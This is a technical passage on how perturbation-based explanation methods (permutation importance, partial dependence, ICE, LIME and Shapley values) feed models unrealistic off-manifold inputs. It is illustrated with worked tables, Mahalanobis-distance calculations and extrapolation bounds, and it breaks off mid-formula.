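# Extrapolation and off-manifold inputs in perturbation-based explanations of trained models

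## Trained models, data distributions and explanations by perturbation

Perturbation-based explanations are techniques for finding out how a trained machine-learning model uses its inputs. An analyst changes some of the values in an input, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. The analyst doesn't need to see the model's internals, so the same procedure works on a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote or average) and on a neural network. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) count such methods among the oldest and most popular ways of understanding complex models, but argue against permuting features.

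Their objection starts from dependence between features. A feature is one input variable of a model, such as age, a pixel or a word, and features constrain each other. In a table of people, for example, age limits what the employment column can hold. An analyst who shuffles one of these columns but not the other may create a retired child, an example from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The model still returns a prediction for the retired child, but no training example had any bearing on it. Statisticians call this extrapolation.

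### What a good test score covers

Write $f$ for the trained model. It takes a row of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a prediction, either a quantity such as a house price or the probability of a class. Training starts from rows with known outcomes $y$, and the theory treats these rows as independent draws from a fixed distribution. The part of it that concerns the features alone is the data distribution, $p(x)$. From a large class of functions, indexed by parameters $\theta$, the training algorithm looks for one that solves the problem

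$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X;\theta))\big],$$

in the notation of Borgonovo and colleagues, lightly adapted. The loss $L$ measures how far a prediction falls from the outcome, for instance by the squared difference. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the training rows instead.

The expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs. If a region of the input space has probability 0.001, errors there add at most a thousandth of the largest possible loss, and a region with probability zero adds nothing. Testing on held-out rows weights inputs the same way. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a classifier's generalization error as a probability over the joint distribution of features and outcomes, which a held-out test estimates. A high test score is therefore evidence that the model is accurate on inputs like those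 in the data, but not on other inputs.

The gap can matter even for ordinary inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The word has no connection with atheism outside that collection, so the 94% is a poor estimate of the classifier's accuracy on posts from elsewhere.

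### Two features with correlation 0.9

Two features are enough to show most of the problem. Hooker and Mentch run simulations in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each uniform between 0 and 1 and are linked by a Gaussian copula with correlation parameter 0.9. To sample from this copula, an experimenter draws two normal variables with that correlation and replaces each with its percentile, which gives two positively correlated uniform variables. A further transformation can then give each feature any distribution without changing the dependence between their ranks.

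On a plot, the points form a narrow band along the diagonal of the unit square. This band shows the joint distribution $p(x_1, x_2)$, which describes how often each pair of values occurs. The marginal distribution $p(x_2)$ describes $x_2$ regardless of $x_1$. It is flat here, with nine in ten values between 0.05 and 0.95. The conditional distribution $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ describes $x_2$ among rows that share a value of $x_1$, and it is much narrower. When $x_1$ is 0.9, nine in ten values of $x_2$ lie between about 0.67 and 0.97.

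If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are instead drawn independently from their marginal distributions, the pairs follow the product distribution $p(x_1)\,p(x_2)$. Each feature has the same distribution as before, but the points now fill the whole square instead of only the band.

The two distributions differ most in the corners. For example, the probability that $x_1$ is in its lowest quarter and $x_2$ in its highest is 1 in 16 under the product distribution but roughly 1 in 15,000 under the joint distribution. A test set of 1,000 rows drawn from the joint distribution will therefore almost always contain no point in that corner, so a model could return any value there without changing its test score.

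### Shuffling a column

The table below has five rows, and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is exactly 0.9. Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and predicts the outcome perfectly on all five rows.

| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Outcome and prediction | $x_1$ after shuffling | New input | New prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | (5, 1) | 11 | 64 |
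| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | (1, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 2 | (2, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3 | (3, 3) | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4 | (4, 5) | 13 | 4 |

The right-hand half of the table is a calculation of permutation importance, the rise in a model's loss when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows. For feature $j$ and $N$ rows,

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

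where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its $j$-th entry taken from a randomly chosen row. The inputs that go to the model are the original rows with one column reordered. Over many shuffles they follow a product distribution in which feature $j$ varies independently of all the others, while those others keep their dependence among themselves.

For this shuffle, the importance of $x_1$ is 80/5 = 16, which is also the average over all possible shuffles. The first row contributes 64 of the 80, and its new input, (5, 1), is the farthest from any row in the data. This is not a problem here, because the formula $2x_1 + x_2$ holds at (5, 1) by stipulation. With a fitted model, the formula might not hold there, and four-fifths of the score would depend on how the model extrapolates.

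Breiman devised the measure for random forests. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data that leaves out about a third of the rows. He shuffled the feature within those left-out rows and reported the percentage rise in misclassification. The results can be informative. In data on how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, shuffling one vote tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats. A forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

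### Sweeping a feature through its range

An importance score gives no hint of direction. To see whether predictions rise or fall with a feature, analysts commonly use the partial dependence plot (PDP), which comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. The analyst sets the feature to one value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each value on the horizontal axis:

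$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{v,j}\big),$$

with $x_i^{v,j}$ standing for row $i$ after its $j$-th entry has become $v$. At $x_1 = 5$ the five inputs are (5, 1), (5, 2), (5, 4), (5, 3) and (5, 5), and the average prediction is 13. At $x_1 = 1$ it is 5. A full sweep over the five values of $x_1$ sends 25 inputs to the model, every combination in the grid, and 20 of them match no row in the data.

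Averaging over every value of $x_2$, even those that are unrealistic for a given $x_1$, keeps the effects of the two variables separate. The plot rises by 2 for each unit of $x_1$, which is exactly the coefficient of $x_1$ in the model. An analyst could instead average only over plausible values of $x_2$. The regression line through the five points puts $x_2$ at 4.8 when $x_1$ is 5 and at 1.2 when $x_1$ is 1, so the averages become 14.8 and 3.2, a slope of 2.9. The extra 0.9 comes from $x_2$, which tends to rise with $x_1$.

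Averages can also hide things. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated an outcome that falls with one feature in half of the cases and rises with it in the other half, depending on the sign of a third feature. They fitted a boosted ensemble of trees to 1,000 such observations, and the PDP came out nearly flat. Their remedy, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, leaves out the averaging and draws one line per row:

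$$\mathrm{ICE}_{i,j}(v) = f\big(x_i^{v,j}\big).$$

The PDP is the mean of the ICE curves. The ICE curve for row 1 of the table shows predictions of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 at the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 1). Only the first input is a real observation. Goldstein and colleagues point out that every ICE curve has one point from the data and that the rest are extrapolations. They suggest marking the observed point with a dot.

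### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's average behaviour over a dataset, from local ones, which concern a single prediction. Permutation importance and the PDP are global. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is local. It generates variants $z$ of the input $x$, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the answers:

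$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ is a string of zeros and ones recording which parts of $x$ remain in $z$, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ decreases with the distance between $z$ and $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The variants are made by deleting random words from the original document or greying out random patches of the original image.

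LIME uses a different sampling scheme for tables of numbers, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, reconstruct from the default software. LIME divides each feature into four bins at its quartiles. To generate a new input, it picks one of the four bins for each feature with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data there. It generates 5,000 inputs this way. Because LIME picks each feature's bin independently, however strong the correlation between two features in the training set, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling".

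For the copula pair, that puts about 310 of the 5,000 inputs in the corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, whereas 5,000 rows of real data would have a third of a row there on average. The weights do little to reduce the influence of these inputs. By default the weight is $\exp(-m/(1.5d))$, where $m$ is the number of features whose bin differs from that of the row being explained and $d$ is the total number of features. With two features, an input that differs in one of them has a weight of 0.72. An input that differs in every feature has a weight of 0.51, regardless of the number of features.

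### Shapley values and the missing features

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. In the version for models the features are the players, and the prediction for one row is what they earn together. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

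which is the change that feature $i$ makes on joining, averaged over all orders in which the features could join.

Most models cannot accept a row with entries missing, so the analyst must fill the gaps, and $v$ depends on how. The marginal value function takes the absent features $\bar S$ from another row $x'$ of the data, whatever the present features are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

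The conditional value function fills them with values that are plausible given the features that are present:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a third option, a single fixed reference such as all zeros or the data mean. It also notes that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

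Row 5 of the table, the input (5, 5) with prediction 15, shows how much the two versions can differ. Both start from the average prediction, 9, when no features are present. The marginal version computes $v(\{1\})$ from the same five inputs as the PDP at $x_1 = 5$ and gets 13. For $v(\{2\})$, it averages the predictions for (1, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5), (4, 5) and (5, 5) and gets 11. Averaging over the two possible orders of adding the features gives 4 points to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, in proportion to their coefficients.

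The conditional version requires the distribution of $x_2$ given that $x_1$ is 5. Only one row has that value, which is far too few to estimate a distribution, so we use the regression line again. The two intermediate values become 14.8 and 14.6, and the credit is 3.1 for $x_1$ and 2.9 for $x_2$. Both pairs of credits add up to 6, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The conditional split is nearly even because each feature contains most of the information in the other. Researchers still disagree about which split should count as the explanation.

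The conditional distribution is hard to estimate for other datasets too, not only for the five-row table. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) observes that it can't be read directly off the sample when the data are high-dimensional or continuous. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, defines SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Its derivation then replaces this with the marginal expectation, in a line marked "assume feature independence", to make the computation manageable.

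The standard implementation therefore runs the model on inputs that combine feature values from two different rows of data. Frye and colleagues show a few examples made from handwritten digits, in which some pixels come from the digit being explained and the rest from a different image. They call such inputs off-manifold. The data manifold is the thin surface near which real inputs lie because their features constrain each other.

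An input can be plausible even if it isn't in the data. A model is useful because it predicts for rows that nobody has recorded yet, and (2, 1) would hardly look out of place in the five-row table. In a trial of treatments for depression, Goldstein and colleagues switched each patient's treatment in the model to see how the same patient might have fared on the other one, which is a reasonable question. The input (5, 1) and the retired child are harder to defend, yet permutation importance, PDPs, ICE curves, tabular LIME and marginal Shapley values all use inputs like these, some of them in large numbers. It is unclear what we can learn about a model from an explanation if much of it depends on inputs that never occur.

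## When an input lies outside the data, and how perturbation puts it there

An input can differ from the training data in several ways. A patient may be older than everyone in the data, or may have a common age and a common diagnosis that rarely occur together. Other inputs are self-contradictory. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) lists some that an analyst can create by combining values from different rows, such as people who graduated from high school before they were born, or patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Researchers use at least five criteria for whether an input lies outside the data, and the criteria disagree about cases like these.

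### Five criteria

The simplest criterion checks each feature separately and counts an input as out of range if any value is above that feature's maximum or below its minimum in the training data. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a patient who is older or younger than everyone in the training set. A range check cannot detect the unrealistic inputs that shuffling creates, because every value in a shuffled column comes from that column. A shuffled row that describes a retired child passes the check, since the data contain both children and retired people.

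The convex hull of the training data is the set of all weighted averages of its rows. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) follows the common definition of interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. Because the hull depends on combinations of features, an input can be within the range of every feature but outside the hull, as (5, 1) is in the five-row table of the previous section.

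The density $p(x)$ describes how often inputs like $x$ occur. An input counts as outside the data if $p(x)$ is below a threshold that someone has to choose. Algorithms can judge whether a point is out of distribution, but Mase and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to say exactly where the support of a distribution ends.

The data manifold has a more exact definition. Frye and colleagues suppose that a small number of hidden variables generates the features. If $k$ hidden variables generate $d$ features and the noise is negligible, the features obey $d-k$ equations

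$$\Psi_j(x_1,\dots,x_d) = 0, \qquad j = 1,\dots,d-k.$$

Suppose a table of rectangular building plots has columns for length, width and area. Any two columns determine the third, so every row satisfies one equation, area − length × width = 0. A plot of 10 by 20 metres has an area of 200 square metres. If an analyst replaces this area with 600 from another row, the left side of the equation becomes 400 instead of 0, even though 600 is an ordinary area for a plot. When the measurements are noisy, real rows satisfy such equations only approximately, so being off the manifold becomes a matter of degree.

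An input is impossible if no real case could have its values, for logical or physical reasons. Data alone can't establish this, so someone who knows the subject has to write down the constraints. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) distinguishes a "distributional mismatch", where a method generates unusual inputs, from a "support violation", where it generates inputs that known constraints exclude.

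| Input | Out of range | Outside the hull | Low density | Off the manifold | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient older than anyone in the data | yes | yes | yes | not necessarily | no |
| Centre of ring-shaped data | no | no | yes | yes | depends on the features |
| Pregnant man | no | yes | yes | yes | depends on the records |
| Retired child | no | yes | yes | no equation to break | no, but very unlikely |
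| Systolic pressure below diastolic | no | yes | yes | no equation to break | yes |
| Rare but real patient | no | often | yes | no | no |

A ring of data is the standard counterexample to the hull criterion. If the rows are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their average is the centre, which is as far inside the hull as a point can be but has no data near it. *Everything all at once* (2025), which deals with mixtures of pesticides, also warns about regions inside the hull with little or no data. The manifold criterion correctly excludes the centre of the ring, because the centre does not satisfy $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1 = 0$.

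The blood pressure example, by contrast, is hard to describe in terms of a manifold. The inequality "systolic is above diastolic" rules out half of the plane but leaves the data free to fill a region of the other half, so there is no thin surface for an input to leave. The retired child poses a similar problem, because age and employment are linked only by a rule of thumb about who retires, not by an equation.

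Hooker and Mentch note that if a model includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. With male and pregnant each coded as 1, the real rows are at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a pregnant man is at (1, 1), outside the triangle they form. That point also violates the equation male × pregnant = 0, which the real rows satisfy. Whether it is impossible depends on how the records define the columns, since a trans man whom a hospital registers as male can be pregnant. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives a less ambiguous example, a male sea turtle bearing eggs.

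The rare patient might be a 25-year-old who has had a stroke, in a dataset where every other stroke patient is over 50. This patient and the retired child lie in similarly sparse regions of the data. Density is the right criterion for judging the model's accuracy, because an empty region leaves the model unconstrained whether its inputs are missing by chance or because they are impossible. But a hospital needs a prediction for the young stroke patient, and nobody needs one for a patient whose systolic and diastolic blood pressures are reversed. Density is therefore the criterion closest to extrapolation, but whether a prediction is worth having depends more on whether the input is possible.

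### The convex hull in high dimensions

With two features and a large training set, most new rows fall inside the convex hull of the training rows, but with a hundred features almost none do, even if they come from the same distribution.

The reason is that a point lies outside the hull whenever there is some direction in which it is further out than every training row, and a space with many dimensions offers many directions. One to try is the line from the centre of the data to the point itself. Suppose the $d$ features are independent standard normals. A new row then lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. Along the same line the training rows are ordinary standard normal values, and the largest of $N$ such values is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The new row is therefore outside the hull if $\sqrt{d} > \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, or

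$$N < e^{d/2}.$$

With 100 features, the new row is 10 units out, while the furthest of a million training rows reaches only about 5.

*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the threshold for normal data in $d$ dimensions is $e^{d/2}$ points. As $d$ grows, the hull of a training set well below this size contains almost none of the distribution, and the hull of one well above it contains almost all. For 100 features the threshold is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ rows. Data spread uniformly through a ball need even more. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that the hull of $(d/2x)^{d/2}$ points fills a share $e^{-x}$ of the ball in the limit, so filling half of a 100-dimensional ball takes roughly $10^{93}$ points. Balestriero and colleagues quote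 a far lower threshold for the ball, $2^{d/2}/d$, but thresholds of that size are for how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others.

Their experiments on images still support the general conclusion. They ran ImageNet pictures through a trained network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, then kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers per image, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the million training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They also simulated data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The number of rows needed for the hull to contain new points still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds the whole curve. If a dataset has more features than rows, its hull has no volume, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls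 computing it "ultimately useless" for that reason.

The convex hull is therefore too lenient a test for the ring and far too strict for wide tables and images. By this definition, a model extrapolates on nearly every row of its test set, including those it predicts correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. It is also useless for judging explanations of such models, because the real and shuffled rows both lie outside the hull.

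Researchers have tried to keep the convex hull as a test by allowing inputs to lie some distance outside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie outside the hull of the training images but much closer to it than random points would be. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses an enlarged hull for similar reasons. Both approaches require a distance measure and a cutoff, as a density criterion does.

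### What shuffling does to two correlated normals

Density is easy to calculate when the data are normal. Take the copula pair from the previous section and leave out the step that turns the values into percentiles. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normals with correlation 0.9. The usual measure of how unusual a point is among such data is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Its square is

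$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Points with the same $D^2$ have the same density and form an ellipse around the centre. With two features, 95% of real points have a $D^2$ below 5.99.

Because of the correlation, the ellipse is long and thin and runs along the diagonal. It is simpler to describe in coordinates that run along the diagonal and across it:

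$$U = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad V = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Among real points, $U$ has variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and $V$ has variance 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The two are independent, so

$$D^2 = \frac{U^2}{1.9} + \frac{V^2}{0.1} = \frac{U^2}{1.9} + 10V^2.$$

Shuffling $x_1$ makes the points follow the product distribution. The variance of $U$, along the diagonal, falls from 1.9 to 1, and the variance of $V$, across it, rises from 0.1 to 1. Because the formula multiplies $V^2$ by 10, the average of $D^2$ rises from 2 to 1/1.9 + 10, or about 10.5.

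The share of shuffled points outside the 95% ellipse follows from averaging over directions. A shuffled point is equally likely to lie in any direction $\theta$ from the centre, and its squared distance from the centre follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. Hence

$$P(D^2 > c) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{2\left(\cos^2\theta/1.9 + 10\sin^2\theta\right)}\right) d\theta,$$

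and for $c = 5.99$ this comes to 0.46. Nearly half of the shuffled points are in a region that contains one real point in twenty. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation | Average $D^2$ after shuffling | Outside the ellipse that holds 95% of real points | Outside the ellipse that holds 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 46% | 25% |
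| 0.99 | 100.5 | 82% | 72% |

When one of two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$ is shuffled, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the resulting points from the mean is $2/(1-\rho^2)$. This changes little at low correlations but grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. By this measure, the problem is fairly small at correlations of 0.5 or less. At 0.9, a quarter of the shuffled points lie at distances that only one real point in a thousand reaches.

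When the correlation reaches 1, this example becomes a case of the manifold criterion. The data then lie on the line $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, an equation of the kind Frye and colleagues describe, with one hidden variable behind both features. Shuffling takes $x_1$ from one value of the hidden variable and $x_2$ from another, so $x_1 - x_2$ equals the difference between those values instead of 0. $V$ measures this difference, up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

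At a correlation of 0.9, slightly more than half of the shuffled points are still inside the 95% ellipse, and many of those could be mistaken for real rows. But the shuffled points are not a sample from the data distribution, and some researchers reject the explanation for that reason alone. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) defines feature attribution in a way that excludes any method relying on synthetic rows, including LIME and the usual sampling estimate of Shapley values.

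The ellipse suits only roughly elliptical data. For the ring, $D^2$ is zero at the empty centre, so the centre would count as the most typical point. After shuffling, about two thirds of the points lie more than a tenth of the radius from the circle. An analyst who checked only correlations would not expect this, because the correlation between the ring's two features is exactly zero. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn against treating a correlation near zero as independence, and recommend also using at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence.

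### How far each method moves an input

With two features, a shuffled row, a Shapley splice and a pair of independent draws all follow the same product distribution. With more features, their distributions differ. The last column of the next table is for ten standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Among real rows, $D^2$ averages 10 and is below 18.3 for 95% of them.

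| How the inputs arise | Two features: share outside the 95% ellipse | Ten features: average $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 5% | 10 |
| Permutation: one column shuffled | 46% | 26 |
| PDP: one feature set to −3, −2, …, 3 in every row | 72% | 53 |
| Shapley splice: half the features from each of two rows | 46% | 55 |
| Every feature drawn independently (close to tabular LIME) | 46% | 90 |

Apart from the PDP, the differences depend on how many pairs of features a method separates. Ten features form 45 pairs. Shuffling one column breaks the dependence in the 9 pairs that include it, a splice that takes five features from each of two rows breaks it in 25, and independent draws break it in all 45. In this example, each broken pair adds 1.8 to the average $D^2$. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so adding dependent features makes the problem worse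 for splices and independent draws.

A single shuffled column is harder to detect in a wide table. With 100 such features, real rows have an average $D^2$ of 100 and a standard deviation of 14. Shuffling one column raises the average only to 118, while a half-and-half splice raises it to about 550. Yet the shuffled value still fits the other 99 features poorly. They would predict the original value to within about 0.3, and the replacement is typically off by more than 1.

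A PDP changes only one feature, but the grid determines how far. At $x_1 = 0$, 29% of the two-feature inputs are outside the ellipse, compared with 89% at $x_1 = 2$ and all of them at $x_1 = 3$. Part of this is unrelated to dependence, because 3 is a rare value but has the same weight on the grid as 0. With the grid in the table, 34% of inputs are outside even when the correlation is zero. Molnar and colleagues note that an equally spaced grid can produce unrealistic values even for independent features, particularly if the feature is skewed and has outliers, because many grid points land in the gap between the outliers and the rest. They advise using quantiles or randomly chosen observed values instead, which would lower the share of inputs outside the ellipse from 72% to about 46%, the same as for permutation.

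Shapley calculations splice two rows together, taking any number of features from the row being explained and the rest from a background row. Taking just one feature from the explained row separates as few pairs of features as shuffling one feature does, and an even split separates the most. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained predictions on US census data with 12 features, using 1,500 sets of present features and 40 background rows for each prediction, or 60,000 inputs per explanation. Of the 4,096 possible sets, all but the empty one and the full one mix two people. Patel used real people as the background because cluster averages, a common way to save time, would have averaged the numerical codes for occupation and produced values that match no occupation.

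LIME has a similar problem with categories. Software often stores occupation as a set of columns, one per occupation, with a 1 in the right column and 0 elsewhere. Patel points out that if LIME perturbs these columns independently, it produces rows with two occupations or none. If an analyst tells LIME which column is categorical, it redraws the occupation as a whole, but still without accounting for the person's age or education.

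In a test by Burger, noise with the same correlations as the data produced physically impossible rows about as often as independent noise did. The test used the same census data, with five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, one generator added independent normal noise to the person's values, scaled to the spread of each feature, and another added noise with the covariance matrix of the training data. Burger counted the rows that were physically impossible, such as those with a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week. These made up 72.86% of the rows with independent noise and 73.20% of the rows with correlated noise.

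The likely cause is that most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time, so about three rows in four get a negative value in at least one of the two columns. Matching the noise's covariance to the data has almost no effect on these support violations, but it does reduce the distributional mismatch. In the two-feature example, independent noise of the same relative size around real rows puts 54% of inputs outside the 95% ellipse, while correlated noise puts only 22% outside.

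## What models predict where they have no data, and the effect of model complexity

A good test score limits a model's errors on shuffled or spliced inputs only if the perturbation never produces an input much more often than the data do. To see why, let $g(x)$ be the average outcome of cases with features $x$, and let $q$ be the distribution of the perturbed inputs. The model's expected squared error on them is

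$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(f-g)^2\big] = \int (f-g)^2\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,(f-g)^2\right].$$

This is the error on real inputs, with each input weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$. If the ratio never exceeds some number $B$, the error on perturbed inputs is at most $B$ times the error on real ones. Without such a bound, a model can have a tiny test error and still be badly wrong on the perturbed inputs.

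Suppose a model of the copula pair is off by 10 in the corner where $x_1$ is in its lowest quarter and $x_2$ in its highest, and exactly right everywhere else. That corner contains one in 15,000 real rows but one in 16 shuffled rows, so the expected squared error is 100/15,000, or 0.007, on real rows and 100/16, or 6.25, on shuffled ones.

For two standard normal features with correlation 0.9, the ratio is

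$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \approx 0.44\,\exp\!\big(4.5V^2 - 0.24U^2\big),$$

where $V$ and $U$ are again the positions across and along the band of data. The ratio is 0.27 at (1, 1), about 3,500 at (1, −1) and about $2\times10^{15}$ at (2, −2).

Unbounded ratios are common. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives the example of a shift from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution to a Gamma(2, 1) distribution, for which the ratio at $x$ is $x$. The paper identifies the tails of the ratio as crucial for controlling error. Shuffling correlated normals makes those tails very heavy. At correlations below 0.5, the average of $(q/p)^2$ over real rows is still finite, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a weaker guarantee that uses the fourth power of the errors on real rows. At correlations of 0.5 or more, the average is infinite, so this guarantee fails too.

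Statisticians who know that a model will face a different distribution of inputs often use importance weighting, which multiplies each training row's loss by $q(x)/p(x)$. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Weighting is little help with shuffled inputs, because the training set usually has no row in the corner to weight. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the ratio does not exist. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2026) point out that without further assumptions even $g(x)$ has no definite value there, so the data cannot determine what a correct prediction would be.

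This argument shows only that the error can be large. Hooker (2004), in *Diagnosing extrapolation*, makes the stronger claim that flexible predictors, "by their very nature, are not controlled at points of extrapolation". *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) divides this concern into two problems: predictions that do not reflect the true relation and predictions with high variance. Which problem occurs depends on the model, and more flexible models do not always extrapolate worse.

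### Polynomials

With polynomials, the effect of flexibility has an exact formula. Suppose the data cover the interval from −1 to 1, the true relation and the fitted one are both polynomials of degree at most $d$, and they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere in the interval. Their difference is then also a polynomial of degree at most $d$. Outside the interval it can be as large as $\varepsilon\,|T_d(x)|$ but no larger, where $T_d$ is the Chebyshev polynomial

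$$T_d(x) = \cos(d\arccos x) \ \text{ for } |x|\le 1, \qquad T_d(x) = \tfrac12\Big[\big(x+\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^d + \big(x-\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^d\Big] \ \text{ for } x > 1.$$

Inside the interval, $T_d$ oscillates between −1 and 1 and reaches these limits $d+1$ times. No other error can grow faster outside the interval. If one did, it could be scaled down to equal $\varepsilon T_d$ at some point outside. The difference between the two curves would then change sign between each pair of neighbouring points where $T_d$ reaches its limits, giving $d$ roots inside the interval and one more outside. But a polynomial of degree $d$ cannot have $d+1$ roots unless it is zero everywhere.

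The table gives the largest possible error as a multiple of $\varepsilon$.

| Degree | At $x = 1.1$ | At $x = 1.5$ | At $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 9 | 26 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 61.5 | 362 |
| 10 | 42 | about 7,560 | about 262,000 |

The point 1.5 is only a quarter of the data's width past the edge of the data. Each additional degree multiplies the largest possible error at that point by about 2.6, so a polynomial of degree 10 that is accurate to 0.01 on the data can be off by 75 there.

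Ordinary noise has a similar effect on average. Suppose an analyst uses least squares to fit a polynomial of degree $d$ in $V$ to a large number $n$ of rows from the two correlated normals, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the outcomes. The variance of $V$ is 0.1 among real rows and 1 after shuffling. The variance of the prediction averages $(d+1)\sigma^2/n$ on real rows. On shuffled rows, it averages $11\sigma^2/n$ for degree 1, about $150\sigma^2/n$ for degree 2 and about $2{,}370\sigma^2/n$ for degree 3. Shuffling multiplies the average prediction variance by 5.5 for a straight line and by about 590 for a cubic.

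A low degree has its own cost if the true relation is not a polynomial. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study very smooth functions measured at $N+1$ equally spaced points with errors of up to $\varepsilon$. For a least-squares polynomial of degree $M$, the extrapolation error has a part that comes from approximating the function, which shrinks geometrically as $M$ rises, and a part that comes from the noise, which grows exponentially. The two roughly balance at

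$$M^* = \frac{\log(Q/\varepsilon)}{\log\rho},$$

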